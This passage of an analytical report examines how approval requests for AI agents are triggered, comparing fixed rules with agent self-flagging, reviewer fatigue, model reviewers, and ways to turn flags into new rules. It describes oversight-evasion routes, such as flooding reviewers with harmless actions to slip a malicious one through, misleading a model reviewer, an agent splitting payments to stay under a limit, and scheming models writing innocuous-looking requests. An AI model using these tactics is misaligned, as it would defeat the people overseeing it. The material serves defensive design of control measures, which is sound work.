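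Michels and colleagues list confusion about what set off an alarm as one cause of fatigue. Approval requests often cause the same confusion. Wang and colleagues found that most production prompts show only a one-line command, although a few systems, such as Google's Gemini CLI, give reasons for classifying an action as risky. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

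A disjunctive trigger can at least tell the reviewer which half objected. If errors are independent, the company's 583 requests divide as follows.

| Who objected | Requests | Consequential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and agent | 62 | 56 | 90% |
| Criteria only | 206 | 14 | 7% |
| Agent only | 315 | 24 | 8% |

A reviewer who saw these labels would know to take special care when a request meets the fixed criteria and the agent also flags it. But the same reviewer might start to dismiss requests with only one trigger, including the deletion of the live table (criteria only) and the revocation of the payroll key (agent only).

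The reason for the objection may therefore help the reviewer more than the label. "The nightly payroll program also uses this key" gives the reviewer something to check. But the agent writes that explanation, so it can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes monitoring whether an agent's messages become more confident, or easier to skim, as its reviewer tires. When a fixed criterion triggers the request, ordinary code can generate the explanation, and the agent can't alter it. None of these studies measured whether such explanations make reviewers reject more harmful actions.

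### Separate queues

The company could also use the labels to decide what the reviewer reads first. Suppose the reviewer handles the 62 requests with two objections while fresh, at the testers' early rate of 17%, and the rest while tired, at 5%. Protection is then 56% × 17% + 38% × 5% = 11.4%. That is far better than the 4.7% from reviewing them all while tired, but slightly below the 11.9% from the fixed criteria alone.

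Giving the flags to a different person works better. The first reviewer handles the same 268 requests as before, so the protection from the fixed criteria doesn't change. The second handles the 315 requests that only the agent raised. Even at 5%, the second reviewer adds 24% × 5% = 1.2 percentage points, for a total of 13.1%. Flags can't reduce protection however many false alarms they cause, so the break-even condition no longer applies. This arrangement takes up a second person's time.

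A company with one reviewer can get some of the same benefit by having that person finish the requests triggered by the fixed criteria each day before starting on the agent's flags. The agent would then wait longer for answers to its flags, which would be a problem for urgent actions such as revoking a stolen key.

The Swedish results give some support to separate queues, since staff kept responding quickly to severe alarms as the total number of alarms grew. But the hospital monitors sort alarms by how far a reading is from normal. The company would sort requests by which check triggered them, and an action that only the agent flagged can do as much damage as one that matched a rule.

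### A higher flag threshold

Raising fewer flags is cheaper than hiring a second reviewer. In a response to a US government consultation cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In their own responses, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

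Reviewer fatigue raises the chance of harm at which an agent should ask for approval. In the earlier example, a request costs $2 and the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.04%. Suppose the reviewer's queue contains ten harmful actions that would each cost $10,000, and that every extra request lowers *q* by 0.1 percentage points. One more request then adds $100 to the expected losses from those actions (10 × $10,000 × 0.001), so its total cost is $102 and the threshold for asking rises to about 2%. The agent can't calculate this threshold from its own action alone, because the cost depends on what else the reviewer has to read that day. The company would have to set the threshold or tell the agent how long the queue is.

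A higher threshold also loses some correct flags. Suppose it halves the agent's false-alarm rate to 1.5% but doubles its miss rate to 40%. The combined trigger then catches 88 consequential actions with about 432 requests. If *q* is 80% at 268 requests and falls by 0.1 points with each further one, the three options compare like this:

| Trigger | Requests | Catch rate | *q* | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
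| Fixed criteria alone | 268 | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| With flags, low threshold | 583 | 94% | 48% | 46% |
| With flags, high threshold | 432 | 88% | 64% | 56% |

Here the higher threshold undoes the damage from the flags, but the result is no better than having no flags. It would help more if the agent could drop more of its false flags without losing so many correct ones.

Fewer flags also make it harder to attack the reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to review, adding 50 harmless actions led the reviewer to approve the malicious one 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. An attacker who can plant text for an agent to read might not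 need extra actions, if alarming messages are enough to make the agent flag its ordinary work.

### A model as reviewer

A model reviewer doesn't get tired, so *q* need not fall as requests increase. Codex has a model reviewer called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used it internally. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

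Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it reviewed, more than the 97% that Anthropic considers a sign of careless human review. Judging its quality requires tests in which the right answer is known. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The latter rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI says that most of the additional misses weren't serious.

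If the company's reviewer rejected 90.3% of harmful requests at any load, protection would be 63% with the fixed criteria alone and 85% with flags added. OpenAI made up the test cases, so the real figures could be quite different. But as long as *q* stays constant, flags always help, and the main downside of false alarms is the computing time they use.

The reviewer model receives the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, it can also run read-only checks but rarely does. If the agent mistakenly proposes deleting the live table, and everything in the record suggests that the table is an unused copy, the reviewer model may accept the error. A human reviewer who remembers that the sales team uses the table would reject the deletion.

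After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. In the current version, three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. This partly addresses the practitioner's complaint about an agent that carried on by another route, although the instruction works only if the model follows it.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless. A better reviewer raises *q* but doesn't change *C*, because harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

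An outside test suggests the warning about misleading the reviewer is justified. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% in full-access mode. The difference includes the effect of the sandbox, so it doesn't measure the reviewer alone, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of them even without the classifier.

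Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A company could have a person back up the model that reviews requests, but it matters which requests that person sees. In OpenAI's arrangement, the user hears only about denials, so they can overrule a mistaken denial but can't catch a mistaken approval before the action runs. To catch mistaken approvals, the company would have to send some of the model's approvals to a person before the actions run. It might choose the large payments and table deletions that match its fixed criteria. This would bring back some of the reviewer's workload but keep a human decision where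 the company had asked for one.

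## How each half changes the other

The error formulas use a fixed 20% miss rate for the agent, whatever rules the company has. But an agent usually has some information about the rules. They may be in its instructions, and it can see which of its earlier actions had to wait for approval. If this information changes what the agent flags, its miss rate at work will differ from its miss rate in a test without the rules.

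The agent's performance on the 30 consequential actions that no criterion covers still matters most. If errors are independent, it misses 6 of those and 14 of the 70 that the criteria cover. The table shows how these misses could change once the agent knows the criteria.

| How the agent responds to the rules | Misses among 70 covered actions | Misses among 30 uncovered actions | Agent's overall miss rate |
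|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 6 | 20% |
| Stops flagging whatever the rules cover | 70 | 6 | 76% |
| The same, but wrongly thinks the rules cover 10 more actions | 70 | 14 | 84% |
| Flags less when no rule applies | 14 | 15 | 29% |

An overall miss rate of 76% does almost no harm here, while one of 29% more than doubles the shared misses.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes an AI agent's fixed criteria and counts how often the agent flags the same actions. One may well exist, since papers on agents appear quickly, but for now the evidence is indirect.

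### Leaving it to the rules

An agent that knows payments above $5,000 need approval may see no point in flagging an $18,000 payment. This raises its miss rate, but the rule still sends the payment to review, so the company mainly loses a backup. If the code for the criteria has a 1% chance of being faulty, the expected number of covered actions that get past both checks rises from 0.14 to 0.7. The reviewer also stops seeing requests that both the criteria and the agent flagged, which were the most likely to be consequential.

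The larger danger is that the agent misjudges what the rules cover. It might assume that the rule on deleting a table also applies to deleting every row in it. If it makes this mistake about 10 of the 30 uncovered actions, and would otherwise have flagged 8 of them, the rules and the agent both miss 14 actions instead of 6.

An experimenter could test for this by giving copies of the agent the same row deletions in a simulated database, telling some copies nothing about rules and the others that a rule already sends row deletions to review. If the second group flags fewer deletions, the agent is relying on the rule to catch them. About 40 actions per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 50%, but detecting a rise to 30% would take about 290 per group. Only 30 in every 10,000 of the company's actions are consequential ones that no rule covers, so the experimenter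 would have to write most of the test cases.

The closest evidence comes from agents that work alongside other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's models build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. They scored each program by the share of sepsis cases it caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

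Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and giving the team a written safety specification worked most reliably.

These results may exaggerate what would happen with fixed rules, because a rule isn't a colleague and each coding agent had only a small part of the job. The task also forced a choice between catching more cases and keeping costs down, so some of the gap may come from teams weighing the two differently. Still, the remedy suggests a simple precaution the company could take, which is to tell the agent that it is responsible for every consequential action, whether or not a rule also applies.

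Other evidence is weaker. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, a 2026 study of automated code checks, a model blocked 41% of harmful changes when it was the only checker and 30% when others were checking too. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Treating the absence of a rule as permission

An agent might also reason that if the company worried about payments of $4,500, it would have set the limit lower. Unlike the previous mistake, this one affects only actions that the rules don't cover, so whenever it stops the agent from flagging an action, both the rules and the agent miss it, as in the last row of the table.

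An experiment could give copies of an agent the same $4,500 payment to a new supplier to consider, and vary the approval rule. Some copies would have no rule about payments, and others would have a rule requiring approval for payments of $5,000 or more. If the copies with the rule flag the payment less often, they are treating the limit as permission to make smaller payments. A third group could have the same rule plus a sentence saying that the list of criteria is incomplete, to test whether that restores the flags.

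In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) rewrote records of agents in risky situations so that only one feature changed, then asked models for the next step. One change removed oversight, for example by making an action run automatically where it had previously needed confirmation. Across nine models, this made 45 of 86 originally safe responses unsafe (52%). Increasing the number of people or items affected made only 14 of 78 safe responses unsafe (18%).

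This count includes only cases in which the model was already safe, so it leaves out any that went from unsafe to safe. It therefore doesn't rule out the idea that agents leave work to other checks and become more careful when a check is removed, even though it seems to conflict with that idea. Some of the change may also come from the grading, since a step that is safe when somebody must confirm it can be unsafe when it takes effect immediately.

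In one *AURA-Eval* case, a user wanted to send a marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. In the original version, the agent was supposed to check for sensitive data first, and eight of the nine models held off on sending it. In the altered version, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was then unavailable. All nine models sent the file, and most stopped describing the data as sensitive, although the file was the same.

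The user in this case gave explicit permission, which is much stronger than the absence of a rule. But the case shows that permission can change an agent's assessment of the risk as well as its willingness to act. If the absence of a rule had the same effect, the agent still wouldn't flag the action when asked afterwards whether it was consequential.

### Learning from the rules what to flag

An agent can also treat the rules as examples. If it knows about the table rule, it might work out that deleting every row is just as bad, and flag that too. But it might also conclude that the company cares about payments, deletions and mass emails, and pay less attention to credentials and tax rates.

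The miss rate can therefore rise or fall. Suppose 12 of the 30 uncovered actions resemble something on the list and 18 don't. If the agent's miss rate falls from 20% to 5% on the 12 but rises to 40% on the 18, shared misses rise from 6 to 7.8. If 18 actions resembled something on the list and 12 didn't, shared misses would fall slightly, to 5.7. False alarms could also rise, for example if the agent started flagging every routine payment of $4,900.

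An experimenter could use two lists of rules to test whether an agent learns from them what to flag or only changes how cautious it is in general. Some copies of the agent would get rules about payments and others rules about credentials, and both groups would then face payments and credential revocations that neither list covers. If each group does better on the subject of its own list, the agents are learning from the rules what to flag.

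Written guidance can change when an agent stops. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that adding guidance about quitting to an agent's standing instructions made it substantially safer. But that guidance was about quitting in general, so a list of specific rules might not have the same effect on actions outside the list.

The agent's flags can also affect the rules. A manager who sees the agent repeatedly flag risky revocations may decide that a rule about credentials isn't worth writing. If that rule would have covered 10 of the 30 uncovered actions, leaving it out means that both the rules and the agent miss 6 actions instead of 4, even though the agent is doing as well as before.

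### Cash limits and suspicious deposits

US banks have worked under both kinds of trigger since 1996. They must report any cash transaction above $10,000 and any activity they find suspicious (Takáts, 2006, *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*). The government added the second duty because criminals knew the limit and could stay below it.

Someone with $18,000 in cash can make two deposits of $9,000, and neither sets off the $10,000 cash rule. But a bank that notices several deposits just under $10,000 can report them as suspicious, because few honest customers would have a reason to deposit money that way. The rule helps the bank's judgement because people trying to avoid it deposit money in a recognisable pattern.

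The reporting limit is still $10,000 for most cash transactions. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), businesses such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay under $1,000. The lower limit makes splitting more laborious and easier to notice, since someone with $9,000 would need ten transactions of $900.

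The limits may soon change. The Treasury Secretary told Congress on 15 September that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements, according to *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026).

A bank can recognise splitting only because it knows the limit. Similarly, an operations agent that knows about the $5,000 rule has reason to be suspicious when a supplier asks for four payments of $4,500. Hiding the rules from the agent would stop it from relying on them, but would also make this pattern harder to notice.

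The comparison with banking fails if the agent does the splitting. A bank watches for customers who split transactions, but the operations agent makes the payments itself, and if it splits an invoice to avoid waiting for approval, it is unlikely to report itself. A cumulative limit enforced by code would still work. A bank's report also only gives investigators a lead, while an approval request holds the transaction until somebody agrees.

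### When penalties produce too many reports

The government fines banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. Takáts shows that if the fines are too high, the reports become useless.

In his model, a bank looks at a transaction and gets a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. It can then file a report, which costs *c*, or stay silent. If it stays silent, the government discovers any laundering with probability *I* and charges a fine *F*. With β as the chance of laundering given the signal, the bank reports if

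β × *I* × *F* > *c*

This is like the inequality for when an agent should ask for approval, with the fine in place of the harm.

In a simplified example, 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. It is high for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so the chance of laundering is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. A report costs $100, and the government discovers 5% of unreported laundering. In the full model, the government adjusts its effort and the bank also pays to monitor transactions, but the pattern is the same.

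| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Nothing | 0 | – |
| $500,000 | Transactions with a high signal | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| $2,000,000 | Every transaction | 10,000 | 1% |

With the highest fine, the bank stops separating suspicious transactions from the rest. The government has a report on every laundering transaction but no more idea where to look than if it had no reports, and in the model it prosecutes no more laundering than it would without them. Even a reviewer who never got tired would have this problem.

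Takáts recommends lower fines, and a fee for each report if necessary. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting to $200. Even with the $2,000,000 fine, the bank would then not report after a low signal, because its expected fine of about $112 would be less than the cost of reporting.

He also points out that in the decade before 2006, US fines and reports both rose, while money laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons. Pressure on banks doesn't always dilute their reports. In Italy, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, not only more low-quality ones. In terms of the model, those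 banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

An AI developer could create the same problem by penalising an agent in training for every consequential action it fails to flag and never for a false alarm. The agent could learn to flag all 10,000 actions. The trigger would then catch every consequential action, but only 1% of its requests would be for consequential actions. If the reviewer could see which requests matched the fixed criteria, those matches would still be informative, because 26% of the 268 matching actions are consequential.

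The model also assumes that a bank can only report or stay silent, and that nobody can reconstruct later what it knew at the time. Neither assumption has to hold for an agent. An agent can attach a risk estimate to every action, which lets the company sort 10,000 flags by urgency if the estimates are reasonably accurate. The company can also save the information the agent had and run the agent on it again. The company is therefore in a much better position than the government to penalise careless flags as well as missing ones.

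### Worried nurses

Many hospitals have a rapid-response team of emergency staff who come to an ordinary ward when a patient gets worse. Nurses can call the team because a measurement is abnormal or because they are worried. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* lists typical limits, such as a heart rate below 40 or above 130 beats a minute, or a breathing rate below 8 or above 30. *The Epidemiology of Emergency Calls in a Tertiary Emergency Department* also describes combining objective triggers with subjective concern.

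Few calls to rapid-response teams seem to rest on worry alone. *Vital Signs Predict Rapid-Response Team Activation Within Twelve Hours* covers 474 patients whose nurses or doctors called the team within 12 hours of admission from the emergency department. Staff concern was the reason for 2.7% of the calls (about 13), and low blood pressure for 21.5%. But the study gives only one reason for each call, so a call from a nurse who was already worried when the patient's blood pressure fell would presumably be counted under blood pressure. The 2.7% therefore doesn't show how often staff were worried, or how many of the other calls they would have made without a measurement.

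A nurse's worry would be most useful if it came before the abnormal measurements. There may be time to act on it, since *Incidence of cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths in surgical patients* notes that vital signs often deteriorate up to 48 hours before an unexpected death. In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) looked back at hospital records to see whether calls based on worry were associated with admission to intensive care. They define nurse worry as clinical reasoning combined with intuition that precedes a patient's deterioration. Taken literally, this definition makes worry correct every time, so it can't be used to test whether worry comes first. A better test would be to ask nurses at fixed times whether they are worried about each patient, before anyone takes the measurements.

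Studies of patient outcomes evaluate whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of worry. *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?* cites studies in which cardiac arrests fell by a third after hospitals introduced a team, while the effect on overall deaths was less clear. Two reviews cited in *The Epidemiology of Emergency Calls* found fewer deaths as well.

Hospital criteria are also much less firm than approval rules coded into the harness, which are mandatory from the start. In the hospital described in *Why don't hospital staff activate the rapid response system (RRS)?*, patients were often unstable for hours or days before anyone called for help. An abnormal measurement leads to a call only if a staff member decides to make one, so in practice the trigger can work like a conjunctive one. *Emergency critical care* cites a review in which the best results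 came from experienced, dedicated teams with mandatory activation.

Nurses can notice things about a patient that nobody has measured, such as a change in colour or behaviour. An agent may have little information about an action beyond what the rule already checks, and then its judgement adds less than a nurse's.

### Recording the flag before the rule's verdict

The company could lose information just as a hospital does when it records only one reason per call. Many programs that test "rule matches or agent flags" stop once the rule matches, because the agent's flag can no longer change the result. This saves time and gives the right approval decision, but the company never learns whether the agent would have flagged the action.

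In the running example, the agent could then have missed anywhere from none to all 70 of the covered actions. Even if an audit found all six shared misses, the agent's overall miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. The company couldn't calculate the overlap between the two halves or predict the effect of removing a rule. Magentic-UI has the same gap, because actions that always need approval never reach its judge.

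To avoid this, the harness can require the agent to submit every proposed action with a yes-or-no flag, an estimate of the chance of serious harm and a short reason. The harness saves these in a log that the agent can't edit before it checks the fixed criteria. The agent has to write a little more text for each action, but this takes far less work than a full investigation.

The order matters because some models abandon their own answers when they see somebody else's. Shehata and Li (2026, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*) gave three models problems along with wrong answers attributed to other AI systems. With two such answers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 23%, although its reasoning was valid 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. A message that no rule matched puts much less pressure on an agent than two confident wrong answers,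 but recording the agent's flag before it sees the message removes the risk with almost no drawback.

The saved judgement also has to be the flag that triggers approval. Tang and colleagues found that models often recognise a risk when asked about it and take the risky action anyway. If the company used the judgements only for its statistics and relied on the agent to interrupt itself at work, it would be measuring whether the agent recognises risks rather than whether it stops for them. Any training should also grade flags on actions covered by the fixed criteria as strictly as other flags. Otherwise the agent has no reason to judge those actions carefully, since the rule will hold them anyway.

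Recording the flag first hides only the verdict on the current action from the agent. The agent may still know the rules from its instructions or remember which earlier actions had to wait. To measure the effect of this knowledge, the company could leave the rules out of the agent's instructions in a random half of its sessions and not tell it why an action is on hold. The harness would still enforce the criteria in every session. For every 10,000 actions, each half of the sessions would contain about 15 consequential actions that the criteria don't cover. Reaching 40 in each half would take about 27,000 actions, and somebody would have to find the ones that neither the criteria nor the agent's flags had caught.

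## Turning flags into new fixed criteria

Once the log holds both verdicts on every action, the company can see which types of action the agent flags but no rule covers. Of the 30 consequential actions that the fixed criteria miss, suppose 20 revoke credentials such as the payroll key. The agent flags 16 of these and misses four. It flags eight of the other ten and misses two, so the criteria and the agent still both miss six actions. The manager considers adding a rule about revocations.

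### The procedure

If the manager writes the rule straight away from a few memorable cases, the rule can go wrong in several ways. Each of these steps guards against one.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Log every action with both verdicts | Counting the flagged revocations without knowing how many others there were |
| 2. Record the reviewer's decision and the later outcome | Building rules on mistaken flags |
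| 3. Group the cases that only the agent flagged | Reacting to a single odd case |
| 4. Propose a rule for one group | A rule too narrow to match anything again |
| 5. Replay the rule on past actions | A rule so broad that it floods the reviewer |
| 6. Run the rule on live actions without effect | A rule that fits the old log but not current work |
| 7. Adopt or reject the rule | Trial rules that take effect without anyone deciding |

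The reviewer's decision doesn't settle whether a flag was right, because a revocation can deserve review and still be approved. The company could ask the reviewer on each request whether the action was worth reviewing. Later outcomes are a partial check on the answers. If payroll fails the night after an approved revocation, the flag was right and the approval was wrong. But a rejected revocation has no outcome to check, and a revocation that did no damage may still have been risky.

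Without these records, the company would write most of its new rules about harmless actions, because only 24 of the 315 requests that the agent alone raised were for consequential ones.

How the manager groups the cases affects how broad the rule is. A rule against revoking the payroll program's current key would stop matching once somebody replaced that key. A rule requiring approval for any change to anyone's access would match every time a new employee joined.

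Users of coding agents already make a rule from a single case when they answer a prompt with "always allow". Wang and colleagues observe that these clicks steadily widen what the agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. Yan describes Janus, a tool that turns one permission decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one.

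Software can help draft the new criteria. In *Agent Gym* (2026), an expert describes in ordinary language what an agent got wrong, and a model turns the correction into a rule. If the rule's conditions fail to match, the model cautiously broadens them. The system also checks the new rule for overlap with existing ones before saving it.

For the replay, the company runs the proposed rule over all 10,000 logged actions and counts the matches. The log has to include harmless actions that nobody flagged, because the rule could send too many of them to the reviewer. The replay also lists the revocations that went through without review, and somebody has to read them to find the four that the agent missed.

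A rule will look better than it is if the manager tests it on the same cases that suggested it. The manager can avoid this by drafting the rule from the first 5,000 actions and testing it on the rest, although each half would contain only about eight of the 16 flagged revocations.

A replay can't show how the agent's work has changed since the log was recorded. Suppose the company starts replacing the keys of all 40 of its programs every month. A rule about program keys that caused few false alarms in the old log would now cause 40 a month. Running the rule in shadow mode, where it checks live actions but can't stop them, would reveal this. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes using shadow mode to test updates to an agent's safety policy. A candidate policy must first meet thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. It then runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic before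 it takes effect on a limited scale. If it fails, the old policy stays in force.

Shadow mode doesn't prevent damage, because a revocation that matches the trial rule still goes ahead unless the agent flags it. It also doesn't show whether the reviewer can handle the extra requests, or whether the agent will flag less once it is told about the rule.

People do revise approval rules after using them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run computing jobs. Two refinements to its approval policy came from trying out the deployment, not from flags that the agents raised. Agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, where they might change their own permission settings. They also need approval to submit a job, even if the user has switched off confirmations for routine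 commands.

### What a rule about revocations gains

A rule requiring approval for every revocation would catch all 20 consequential ones. The agent's flags already sent 16 of these to a reviewer, so the rule would add only the four that the agent missed, cutting total misses from six to two. Readers of the log may overestimate the improvement if they also count the 16 flagged revocations, which no rule covered.

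In general, if a type of action includes *n* consequential cases and the agent misses a share *m* of them, a rule that covers them all prevents

*n* × *m*

misses, while the log contains *n* × (1 − *m*) correct flags that suggest the rule. If the agent had flagged all 20 revocations, the log would have made the strongest case for a rule that prevented no misses. If it had flagged only two, the rule would have prevented 18, but the manager could easily have overlooked two requests among about 300. If it had flagged none, only an audit of unreviewed actions would have revealed the problem.

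A flag is worth turning into a rule when the agent flags that type of action inconsistently. The company can test this by giving the agent the same saved information several times. If the agent flags the revocation of the payroll key in eight runs out of ten, its misses are partly random, and a rule would catch the other two. If it always flags the revocation of keys that the payroll program uses but never of keys that the backup program uses, a rule about the backup program's keys might be enough.

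A rule can also back up the agent on a type of action that it already flags every time. The rule would still apply if an attacker persuaded the agent not to ask, or if the company switched to a model that flagged less. But it wouldn't reduce the number of misses today, and it could add false alarms immediately.

### What the rule costs

Suppose the agent revokes 200 credentials, and 180 of those revocations are harmless, mostly of former staff's passwords. The agent already flags about five of the harmless ones by mistake. A rule requiring review of every revocation would add the other 175 or so.

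A narrower rule could require approval only if a program has used the credential in the last 30 days. Suppose this rule matches 18 consequential revocations, including three of the four that the agent misses, and 12 harmless ones that the agent doesn't flag.

| New rule | Total misses | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per miss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | – |
| Any revocation | 2 | 175 | 44 |
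| A credential that a program has used in the last 30 days | 3 | 12 | 4 |

For comparison, adding the agent's flags to the original criteria caused about 12 false alarms for each miss it prevented.

Reviewer fatigue widens the gap between the broad and narrower rules. With the tiring reviewer from the earlier example, the company stops 46% of harmful actions when it has neither rule. Adding the broad rule raises the number of requests from 583 to 762 and lowers the share of harmful actions stopped to 30%. Adding the narrower rule instead raises requests to 598 and leaves the share at 46%, because the extra catches only offset the effect of the extra fatigue. For this reviewer, even a well-aimed rule helps only if the company also cuts requests elsewhere or separates the queues.

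The narrower rule also does not cover two consequential revocations, and the agent flags only one of them. If the agent learned that a rule about revocations existed and stopped flagging them, total misses would rise from three to four.

### Learning from labelled actions

Several systems published in 2026 use a model to draft rules from experience. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier recall of 70.96% for AgentSpec's model-written rules, which suggests why such drafts need testing. Recall measures only what is missing, so it doesn't show how many of the drafted rules were unnecessary.

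*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) separates drafting a rule from deciding whether it takes effect. The system allows or refuses actions using rules such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation". It uses outside feedback as evidence, in the form of labels showing whether each past action should have been allowed.

When the rules produce wrong decisions, a model proposes changes, such as adding a rule or splitting one that is too broad. Ordinary code rejects any change that could make two rules give opposite answers about the same action. The system then replays past wrong and correct decisions under each remaining change. It scores each change on how well it fixes the wrong decisions and, separately, on how well it preserves the correct ones, then chooses the change whose lower score is highest.

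A rule that passes still has no effect until enough labelled actions support it. With the default settings, the system treats every possible error rate as equally likely at first. After *s* supporting cases and no contradictions, the probability that the rule's true error rate is above 5% is

0.95^(*s* + 1)

The rule becomes active once this probability falls below one half, which takes 13 supporting cases with no contradictions, about 32 with one, and about 51 with two. If later contradictions push the probability back up to one half or more, the rule becomes inactive. These settings favour speed. A company that wanted the probability below 5% would need 58 supporting cases, even with no contradictions.

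Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on recorded agent actions from three safety benchmarks. The system started with no rules and received labels for half of the actions after each round. They scored its decisions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and here drops when the system wrongly allows or wrongly refuses an action. With the three benchmarks mixed together, the system scored 0.86 after ten rounds, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method. It reversed 3.8% of previously correct decisions, compared with 8.5% for that method. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the system scored 0.81.

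These scores cover only actions for which the system had an active rule, although the system also came first on the full set when a model judged the rest. About half of the benchmark actions were unsafe, but only 1% of the company's actions are consequential. At that rate, a rule with a good F1 score in the benchmarks could still send far more harmless actions than consequential ones to review.

The company would also need a different threshold. If harmless revocations count as contradictions, both versions of its new rule have error rates far above 5%. Of the revocations that match the broad rule, 90% are harmless, compared with 40% for the narrower rule. But 74% of the actions that match its existing criteria are also harmless. A strict limit makes sense for a rule that refuses actions automatically. A false alarm from an approval rule only leads to an unnecessary request, so the company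 can accept a much higher share of them.

VEPA's search for conflicts between rules may also be unnecessary, because two rules that both require approval can't conflict. That search is one of VEPA's checks on proposed changes, and removing those checks lowered the system's F1 score by 0.13, more than removing any other part.

Finally, the evidence for a new rule can include the same past actions that inspired it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the counts in the rule's favor, and suggest using either separate past cases or only cases that arrive after the rule is written. Shadow mode would provide the second kind, but it delays adoption. With 18 matching consequential revocations per 10,000 actions, the company would have to wait a while for even a modest sample.

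### Learning from failures

In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts rules from observed failures, tool specifications and examples of harmless tasks. A logic program called a solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would permit something that a stated security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the finished set, which stays fixed while the agent works.

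Zhang and colleagues developed rules on half of the attack cases in each of two prompt-injection benchmarks and tested them on the other half. On AgentDyn, the benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the rules cut the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7% for an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-pro. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 76.7% to 60.0%.

Rules developed on the other benchmark, AgentDojo, stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks. Under the same rules, it had completed 75.5% on AgentDojo's own test cases, so a replay on familiar work wouldn't have revealed most of the problem. Half of the 16 rules for AgentDyn weren't active in the AgentDojo rule set, so the two sets were fitted to different kinds of work.

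Most of these rules block actions, which is why bad ones stop so many tasks. Equally broad approval rules would let the tasks continue but send the reviewer too many requests.

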